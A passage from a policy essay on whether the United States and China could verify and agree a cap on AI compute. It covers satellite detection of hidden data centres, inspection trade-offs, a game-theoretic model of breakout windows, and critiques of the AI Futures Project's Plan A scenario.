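Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

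Electricity records have a similar weakness. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the load of about 100 H100s. Inspectors would also have to tell AI sites apart from smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other users with a steady load.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the level of the cap. The table shows how long a training run would take at sites of different sizes if their chips ran at half their top speed.

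| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 100 H100s | 231 days | 6.3 years | 630 years |

A site of 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days but would need more than six years to break a cap of 10^27, so the higher cap is much easier to police against hidden sites. That advantage fades as training methods improve. If they become ten times as efficient each year, in two years a run of 10^25 FLOP will produce what 10^27 produces now, and the same site could complete that run in 23 days.

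A government could also split a training run among hidden sites of 5,000 H100s each, half the size that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government worked hard to conceal it, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on one study of public satellite images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Large sites also employ many people, any of whom might reveal the site. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute, which would help the United States verify a cap without China's permission.

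### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could make cheating very hard to hide by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments seldom agree to this because inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack a base they are checking for banned missiles. An arms agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

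The first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the outside world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Britain similarly resisted inspections of its army and air force in the 1920s and 1930s because it feared they would expose its weaknesses. Limits on battleships succeeded because they did not need such inspections.

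In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could detect any breach at once and learned nothing else, a deal would be possible however quickly one side could break out. A cheater would gain only what it would have gained without a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of competing. A short response window is a problem because inspections are imperfect, and they are imperfect largely because governments restrict them.

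AI looks hard to inspect safely. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on small objects with civilian uses to need the most intrusive checks, and they contrast warships with cyber weapons. AI chips are smaller than warships and do mostly civilian work. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre might copy any customers' data, unpublished training methods and finished models held there, and they would also learn how to sabotage the site. That knowledge might reassure Beijing by giving it a way to answer a breach, but it would also give Washington a reason to keep the inspectors out. China has more to lose from inspections in one respect, because its government keeps more of the country's affairs secret.

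Barnett notes that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible. On this view, whether China or the United States would accept the other's inspectors could depend as much on timing as on technology.

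### How long a follower needs to catch up

Slow detection matters less if a breach needs a long time to succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long a secret programme would take. In its scenario, two countries agree to a three-year pause in which they stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep building chips. The leader is six months ahead and already has AI that can automate the engineering work of building new models.

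The follower has two ways to advance. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader by copying models, methods and published results, which Gan calls diffusion. The larger the gap, the more there is to copy. Each month the follower therefore advances by

a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying.

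Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps pace with the leader by making one month's worth of progress each month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. It therefore copies 13.3% of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower closes the gap quickly at first, then slows down because there is less left to copy. The gap is 3.5 months after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine. By then most of the follower's progress comes from its own research, and it doesn't draw level until month 12. A follower that made a full month's progress each month through its own research alone would draw level after six months.

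Gan gives the general formula for the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. In the example, u is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and dividing it by 0.133 gives 12 months.

Gan takes the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag as inputs from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, and Gan works backwards to find the share that would make these figures fit. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, that share is 81%. The simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

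### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During the pause, the capability gap stays at six months while the number of chips grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later would therefore cover the same gap faster, because it has more chips.

A follower that broke the pause on its first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it began after a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. A government that looked only at the two countries' models would see no change. The catch-up time would shrink faster if compute doubled every three months instead of six. The limit on chip production in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it shrink more slowly by slowing the growth of compute.

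An agreement needs more inspection as the time left to answer a breach shrinks, and Gan asks when that inspection would become too expensive. In Gan's model, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other does not respond. If it is caught in time, it gets 1.0, because the other government restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

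Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, P, satisfies

3.2 × (1 − P) + 1.0 × P ≤ 2.5

so P has to be at least 32%. Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find a breach within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and it reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. With a 12-month window, they need a rate of only 0.032 a month, which means that they would take 31 months on average to find a continuing breach.

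Each country pays 27m for this monitoring, and the most it will pay is 1.5, its gain from pausing rather than racing. An agreement can therefore work only if some rate of discovery m satisfies

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 / 27

The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, after which inspections good enough to deter a breach would cost more than the pause is worth. The table shows the last month in which cooperation is possible under different assumptions about monitoring costs and the leader's restart time.

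| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never possible | never possible | never possible |

Two countries could also do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both. In Gan's example, it extends cooperation to month 25.5.

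### How well the model fits the United States and China

Gan describes the payoffs and costs as illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. Gan's cost of 27 includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If the two governments cared as much about those secrets as about the direct cost, the total cost would double and no agreement could start.

The model's follower also has much less computing power for its research than China does. Its research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States. If Chinese laboratories used their chips as well as American ones, their research would run at about 45% of the American speed. In Gan's nearest case, at 42%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation is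 possible only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the baseline follower. At the baseline cost, an agreement with such a follower could never start.

The model also assumes that both countries are equally likely to win an open race. If the leader could expect 60% of the resulting control instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperation and be more tempted to cheat, and the last possible date would move earlier, to month 2.9. With several times as many chips, the United States might well expect more than half.

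A rival that fears dominance would have a more basic objection to the deterrence rule, because a 32% chance of discovery leaves a 68% chance that a breach succeeds. The governments in Gan's model accept this because the assumed payoffs make a breach a bad gamble for the cheater. But Chinese officials who worry about American motives do not know the American payoffs. If a successful breakout were worth 5 to Washington instead of 3.2, inspectors would need a 62.5% chance of catching it, and at the baseline cost the agreement could work only if a breakout took at least 17.7 months. If Beijing instead insisted that the chance of an undetected American breach stay below 10%, it would need a discovery rate of 0.19 a month with a 12-month window, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what either gains from cooperating.

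These calculations also assume that someone acts on a discovery. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. A delay of even a few months would use up most of the window in Gan's model.

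Fear of AI itself could also weaken the threat to respond. Gan's baseline gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. Under the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

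### When the leader breaks out

Gan derives the window for a breakout by the follower but assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader throughout the pause. The leader's breakout is the one that a rival afraid of dominance cares about. The leader has no gap to close, so its window depends on how much further it must go before the follower can no longer recover.

Gan tests an alternative in which the leader's window shrinks as its stock of chips grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation remains possible only until month 12.4 instead of 18.9. If the leader would need 18 months, the date does not change. By the same formula, cooperation would end at month 5.7 if a breakout needed nine months of progress, and would be impossible from the start if it needed six.

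Idle chips shorten the window further. At full speed, Gan's leader spends half its compute on making its AI more capable. If it put all its compute into a breakout, its research would run 1.4 times as fast, and 12 months of progress would take 9.3. The same progress would take seven months with four times the usual compute and less than five with ten times. Such a breakout would be easy to see, because millions of chips would have to stop serving customers or start up after standing idle. A breakout on hidden chips would be slower but might go unnoticed until it had finished. The leader would therefore have to choose between speed and secrecy, provided inspectors watched the large sites closely enough to detect a fast breakout.

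The window could be far shorter than any of these figures if the leader already knew how to build the model it wanted. Millions of idle chips could finish a large training run within days. Gan's months of progress include the search for new methods, which a government could skip if it had done that research before the pause. China would have to respond before the run finished, because Washington could not prove afterwards that it had deleted the model.

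A cap agreed early gives the follower much more warning of a breach than the same cap agreed late, because research speeds up as better models automate it. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating engineering work to outperforming human scientists in every field. The first half of that improvement takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If both countries paused at the halfway point, the leader would need only about three months to finish once it resumed at full speed.

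China's response would also have to work. Gan assumes that once a country restarts, both are back in an even race. That is plausible when the leader catches the follower cheating, but a follower that restarted seven months behind with a fifth of the chips would probably still lose, only more slowly. To deter Washington, a Chinese response would have to take away what the Americans had gained, for example by disabling the chips with switches agreed in advance. Slow links between groups of chips, or a limit on stocks of idle chips, would instead give China more time to respond.

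### A narrower gap and a shorter warning

A smaller American lead reassures the follower partly by giving it more time to respond. Suppose either country would become dominant if it got 18 months ahead, and both advance at the same speed when they break out. With a seven-month lead, the United States needs 11 more months of progress. If a cap had cut its lead to one month, it would need 17, so China would have six more months to detect and answer an American breach.

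If its lead shrank from seven months to one, the United States would also lose six months of warning. Against a seven-month US lead, China would need 25 months of progress to become dominant, seven to draw level and 18 to pull ahead. Against a one-month lead, it would need 19. If Washington considered merely losing first place a defeat, as Gan's model does, its warning time would fall from seven months of Chinese progress to one.

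A smaller gap in chips also affects American warning time. Gan calculates the initial lead needed to make cooperation possible with a follower that relies entirely on its own research. The table also gives results from the same formula for the 2025 ratio of five to one and the naval treaty's ratio of five to three.

| Leader's chips to follower's | Lead in models needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 5:1 | 4.3 months |
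| 4:1 | 4.9 months |
| 2:1 | 7.3 months |
| 5:3 | 8.2 months |
| 1:1 | 11.6 months |

On Gan's numbers, the average American lead of seven months would leave enough time to catch a Chinese breach at today's ratio of chips, but not if a treaty allowed China three-fifths as many chips as the United States, or an equal number. An equal ceiling would therefore ease China's fear the most but leave the United States the least time to catch a breach.

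Washington could lengthen its own warning time by keeping China behind. In the model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader raises that to 14.9 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. American officials hope for these effects from protecting laboratory secrets and restricting chip exports, but to Beijing the same measures look like preparations for dominance.

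Better inspection can make up for a narrower gap without this drawback. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to 3.45, and an agreement could begin even if the follower had equal compute and was six months behind. But inspection also means letting foreign officials see inside data centres. The more of its lead Washington gave up, the more access it would need to Chinese sites, and Beijing would probably demand the same access in return.

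## Whether terms exist that both states would accept

Inspectors can check only what both governments have agreed to, and each government will agree only to terms it prefers to no deal. Bargaining theorists call the terms that both would accept the bargaining range. In the earlier dispute worth 1,000 points, China could expect 350 from a war and the United States 550, so the range included every settlement that gave China between 350 and 450. Its width was the 100 points that the two countries would have lost by fighting.

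### When a range exists

For an AI cap, the risk of disaster takes the place of the cost of war in that example. Suppose a race ends in disaster with probability d, and a cap lowers that probability to q. A disaster is again worth nothing to anyone. If the race ends safely, American officials expect their country to hold a share u of the influence that AI brings, and Chinese officials expect theirs to hold a share c. A deal would give China a share x and the United States the rest.

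China gains from the deal if x(1 − q) is more than c(1 − d), and the United States gains if (1 − x)(1 − q) is more than u(1 − d). Some value of x satisfies both only if

(u + c)(1 − d) < 1 − q

Suppose racing carries a 25% risk of disaster and a cap carries 5%. If both governments expect the United States to end up with 80% of the influence in a race, China would accept any share above 16% under a cap, and the United States would concede up to 37%. But if China expected to end up with half while the United States still expected 80%, China would need more than 39%. No deal could then satisfy both, because their forecasts would add up to 130% and the danger of racing would be too small to make up for the excess.

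The range of terms both states would accept therefore widens as they fear AI more and narrows as they become more confident of winning. Nobody can measure influence or these risks precisely, but the formula shows which disagreements could prevent a deal.

### What Plan A would require

The fullest attempt to write such a deal down is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario written as a history of the years up to 2040, whose recommended course is called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries pursue their own interests. The scenario therefore tests whether Beijing would accept the deal but assumes that Washington would.

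In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the scenario, describes the deal's first year. All new training runs stop, while existing models stay available to customers. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, the two governments account for everyone who holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each sends inspectors to the other's sites, and together they control where factories send new chips.

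Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, so neither may build a stronger model than the other. Companies publish almost all their research. In 2035 the two governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says he wants to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

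Inspectors would not find every chip. Alexander says they could track 98.5%, while in the scenario each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The 0.001% threshold implies a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 2.8 million. Running at half speed in one place, that many chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight days. The AI Futures Project does not expect anyone to gather them in one place. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of its members estimates a chance of about 10% that a secret project would match the best human experts before 2040 without being caught.

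The scenario also gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and other countries 45%. The American advantage over China in chips would fall from five to one in 2025 to 1.75 to one. China would then have 57% of the American total, slightly less than the 60% in battleships that the Japanese navy came to resent. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run 75% more copies than China.

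Beijing would lose its main fear, because American models could not pull ahead of Chinese ones. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders would accept partly because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Washington would get inspectors inside Chinese data centres and much slower progress toward AI that nobody can control. In exchange, it would give up its lead in models, its companies' secret methods and most of its advantage in chips.

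### The odds its authors give it

The AI Futures Project compared Plan A with four other courses the United States might take. The table uses figures Hamamoto took from the scenario's supplements. The odds of adoption are ranges that cover the estimates of five team members. The last two columns are the estimates of one member, Eli Lifland, who has little confidence in the exact numbers.

| Course | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
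|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Plan C+: slow down through American regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Plan D: race at almost full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The team rates its preferred plan among the least likely, and all five members rate Plan D the most likely. In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 5 to 20% chance to a broader category, Plan A "or something like it".

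Even if governments adopted Plan A, it might not last. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the team puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. Combined with the odds of adoption, this leaves a 2 to 8% chance that governments adopt Plan A and still keep to it a decade later.

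Lifland's estimates can also go into the formula. They give racing a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover and Plan A a 28% chance. If the United States expected to win 80% of the influence in a race and China expected to win 50%, China would accept any share above 17%, and the United States would concede up to 72%. The two governments could find a deal within that wide range without agreeing on who was ahead.

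But the range depends on how dangerous the two states think AI is, and the team's own estimates differ. In a looser comparison, Kokotajlo put the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 10%, and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt put it at 55%. Team members put it at 70 to 81% under Plan A. With Greenblatt's figure and 75% for Plan A, China would want at least 37% and Washington would concede at most 41%. Officials who thought racing slightly safer than Greenblatt does would find no range unless they were also less confident of winning.

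### Terms that fail in one capital or the other

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is about how it divides the benefits. The plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, but he argues that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see them as "technologically enforced containment". In his view, better inspection cannot help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

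The formula mostly supports his view of inspection. In the earlier case with no range, the United States expected 80%, China expected 50%, and a cap left a 5% risk of disaster. If perfect inspection removed that risk, China would accept as little as 37.5% and Washington would concede up to 40%, opening a range only 2.5 points wide. If China expected 60%, even perfect inspection would not open a range.

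Some readers of Plan A reached Friedman's conclusion by considering what China would accept. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that made American superiority official. If so, Mowshowitz thinks, there are probably no terms both states would accept, because even a wise and cooperative American government could not concede equality without getting a lot in return.

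But the two governments might value different parts of a deal. Plan A gives China equality in models, which its leaders could present at home as parity, and gives the United States more chips, which would support a larger AI workforce. A Chinese government that cared most about status and an American one that cared most about economic strength might both accept that bargain. The 35 to 20 split would be the weak point, since China's smaller share would be obvious in Beijing.

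Mowshowitz points out that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made governments want them, and that the gains from this one would be very large. He compares such a shift to the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which few people would have predicted that January. The comparison is better evidence of how fast one government can change its own policy than of what two rivals can agree on.

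American politics could block a deal even if a president wanted one. Friedman notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls spending, and that courts would hear the owners' complaints. The Senate would have to consent to a formal treaty. Opponents could draw on the National Institute for Public Policy's argument that China benefits from trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing the parts it dislikes. The institute concludes that rules China proposes would mostly hold back the United States.

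Other countries would have demands too. The plan relies on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the chips or the machines used to produce them, and Friedman expects them to bargain for security guarantees and exemptions. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that a foreign power was meant to be able to destroy. Meeting all these demands would leave less for Washington and Beijing to divide.

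### Who would decide what the ceiling forbids

Both countries would raise Plan A's ceiling together, but someone would have to decide when to raise it and what counts as exceeding it. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way the countries would make the rules. Each would see the other's research, and they would argue about whatever looked dangerous. A critic asks in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* what happens when they can't resolve the argument.

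The critic cites an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds early signs, in 2031, of a way to let AI keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because testing a model before release would no longer show what it might learn later. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The general rule in the scenario is that a practice ends everywhere once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe.

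The critic argues that agreements normally limit what the parties can fight over, whereas this one leaves them to fight over each case as before, with each able to destroy the other's newest data centres. Either could also threaten to do this in an unrelated dispute. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' newest data centres. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would trigger it on impulse.

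One team member replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The team member added that openness and the threat of destruction would still be a big improvement on the present, even with every dispute left to case-by-case bargaining. That may be true for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI. A follower that fears dominance has more reason to want a written procedure, because it expects to lack bargaining power.

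The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does have a procedure for emergency changes to a threshold, which lapse unless the United States and China both approve them. Requiring both governments to agree protects the weaker one, but the result then depends on what happens when they disagree. In any dispute, the country that wants slower progress gets its way if the ceiling stays where it is until both approve an increase, and the country that wants faster progress gets its way if the ceiling rises on a timetable until both vote to stop. Negotiators would probably fight hardest over this default, and each side's preference could change with its position in the race.

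### Whether China wants a cap

China officially supports international cooperation on AI safety but does not propose any limit on compute. The National Institute for Public Policy mentions the 2025 global action plan, in which Beijing called on countries to cooperate on developing and regulating AI. Friedman adds that China insists just as strongly on national sovereignty, the right to development and domestically made technology. A treaty that guaranteed an American lead would conflict with all three, and foreign inspections of Chinese data centres would conflict with national sovereignty.

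China's domestic AI policy is mostly about getting people and companies to use AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without having the world's strongest model. Beijing would therefore find a ban on models far stronger than China's best easier to accept than a limit on chip stocks. The ban would barely constrain China for now, while the limit would slow the spread of AI through factories and offices.

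The critic doubts that China will feel the need for any cap. The critic puts the American lead in models at about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, power generation and many other industries. China might not agree to one of the most intrusive deals in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect, whereas the scenario assumes that understanding it will change their minds.

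The team concedes part of this in its reply. If China catches up, or never realises that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it has much less reason to want a deal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind generally needs a deal more than the leader does. In the formula, a fall in one side's expected share widens the range of terms both would accept only if the other side's expected share does not rise to match. When Chinese models gain ground, American officials may become less confident, but Chinese officials probably become more so.

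China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, on the grounds that its own is much smaller. A weaker state has good reason to avoid such talks, because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent and inspections would show a stronger rival what to target. The same reasoning would apply to a freeze on chips at a five-to-one ratio. It would apply less to an equal ceiling on both states' models, although China would still have to let Americans in to check it.

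Beijing might still accept some caps. Chinese officials have seldom had to say publicly what limits they would accept, because Washington has offered none. Their alarm over Mythos was about American models that could find flaws in Chinese systems, so a cap aimed at that danger might interest them more than a slowdown of all AI.

### What could widen the range

Relief from export controls is the most obvious concession Washington could offer, and Friedman lists conditional relief among the measures worth trying. Few treaty terms could improve China's position as much. The Institute for Progress projects that letting Nvidia sell China its better chips would cut the American advantage in compute added in 2026 from 10:1 to about 2:1.

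But two things reduce the value of relief from export controls as a concession. First, Washington has already granted some relief without asking for restraint on Chinese AI in return. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Second, Beijing may not give up much for relief because it is trying to become independent of American technology. It held up H200 imports at first and pressed companies to use Chinese chips where they could, since every H200 would take an order from a domestic chipmaker.

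Washington might gain more from relief if it tied that relief to inspection. It could, for example, allow chip sales only to declared data centres that American inspectors may visit, and release each batch only after checking the previous one. Washington could not take back chips already sold, but it could stop further sales, and a chip lasts only a few years. China would get computing power, and the United States would know where it was. The inspections would not cover chips that China made itself, so the programme would become less valuable as Huawei's output grew.

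Sharing the benefits of AI could also help, but even if AI produces enough wealth for everyone, the two governments may not agree on how to divide it. In Alexander's example, the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, and the American one grows by 150% a year while the Chinese one grows by 100%. Both countries become very rich, but after ten years the American economy is nine times the size of China's, and China has as much reason to fear dominance as before. Plan A therefore uses tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

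Even so, the scenario's shares are very unequal. Fees on compute and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000. The team calls this a concession to political reality and does not think it is fair. Its growth figures are speculative, but the ratio would matter at any level of growth, because a Chinese negotiator would have to explain why an American was owed 37 times as much as a foreigner in 2032 and more than 100 times as much in 2035.

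Friedman would start with small steps that either side could undo. He lists notices of large projects, visits to declared civilian clusters, joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, crisis hotlines and a rule that people control any decision to use nuclear weapons. From the start, he would also want withdrawal periods, outside bodies to settle disputes and domestic laws that survive a change of leader. These terms hardly affect who is ahead, so both states could accept them even when they would not both accept a cap.

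For the same reason, small measures would do little to calm a rival that fears dominance. Kydd's work on reassurance implies that a state bent on dominance will willingly make a small concession to win trust. Small steps also take time. Kokotajlo puts the odds at about even that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and two governments that added one modest measure a year would have agreed on two or three by then. The measures would still be useful if a crisis made both sides want a bigger deal, because inspectors would already know the sites and officials would know one another.

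The AI Futures Project has changed its view on whether American regulation or a deal with China should come first. Its scenario has almost no serious American regulation before the deal, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this was possibly a mistake. He now thinks China is more likely to join once the United States has good rules in effect at home, and that Americans want regulation whatever China does. He was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had called the petition reasonable.

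Hamamoto lists the domestic measures that the team proposed that month. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The best Chinese models trail American ones by less than nine months on average, so Chinese laboratories without such a rule might soon have slightly better automated researchers than American companies were allowed to use, though far fewer of them. This would be a real concession to a government that fears American dominance. The rule would also be hard to maintain in Congress unless China followed within a few months.

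### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest limit on AI that both countries have endorsed, but it doesn't require either of them to give up any computing power.

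The Washington summit in September 2026 produced the channel for AI incidents and the plan for talks in November, but no limit on chips, training runs or models. Trump also ruled out slowing American AI. An incident channel helps address the fear that AI will escape control, since each government could warn the other about something like the Hugging Face attack. It does not address the fear that the United States will use AI it fully controls to dominate its rival.

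The R Street Institute favours talks of this kind over a treaty, because it thinks a signed limit helps whichever country plans around it. Talks without a treaty also avoid the hardest part of the bargaining, because neither side has to accept a numerical limit. But a government can leave them without penalty. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

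Kokotajlo also expects a working agreement to look more like constant contact between the two governments than a one-time signing. In an excerpt from his interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials worked out together who would do what even though the two governments distrusted each other and Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. The allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them. Washington and Beijing would need to see uncontrolled AI as a similar common threat, and the American refusal to slow down suggests that Washington does not yet.

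One limited step would be to use the new channel for notices of large training runs. Each government would notify the other before a run above, say, 10^26 FLOP began on its territory. Nobody would have to cancel a run, and inspectors could later compare the notices with what they found. Most of the notices would come from the United States, so it would reveal more than it learned, and the companies would object. But Beijing would get some of the information it now lacks about unreleased American models, and Washington would find out whether China was willing to reciprocate.
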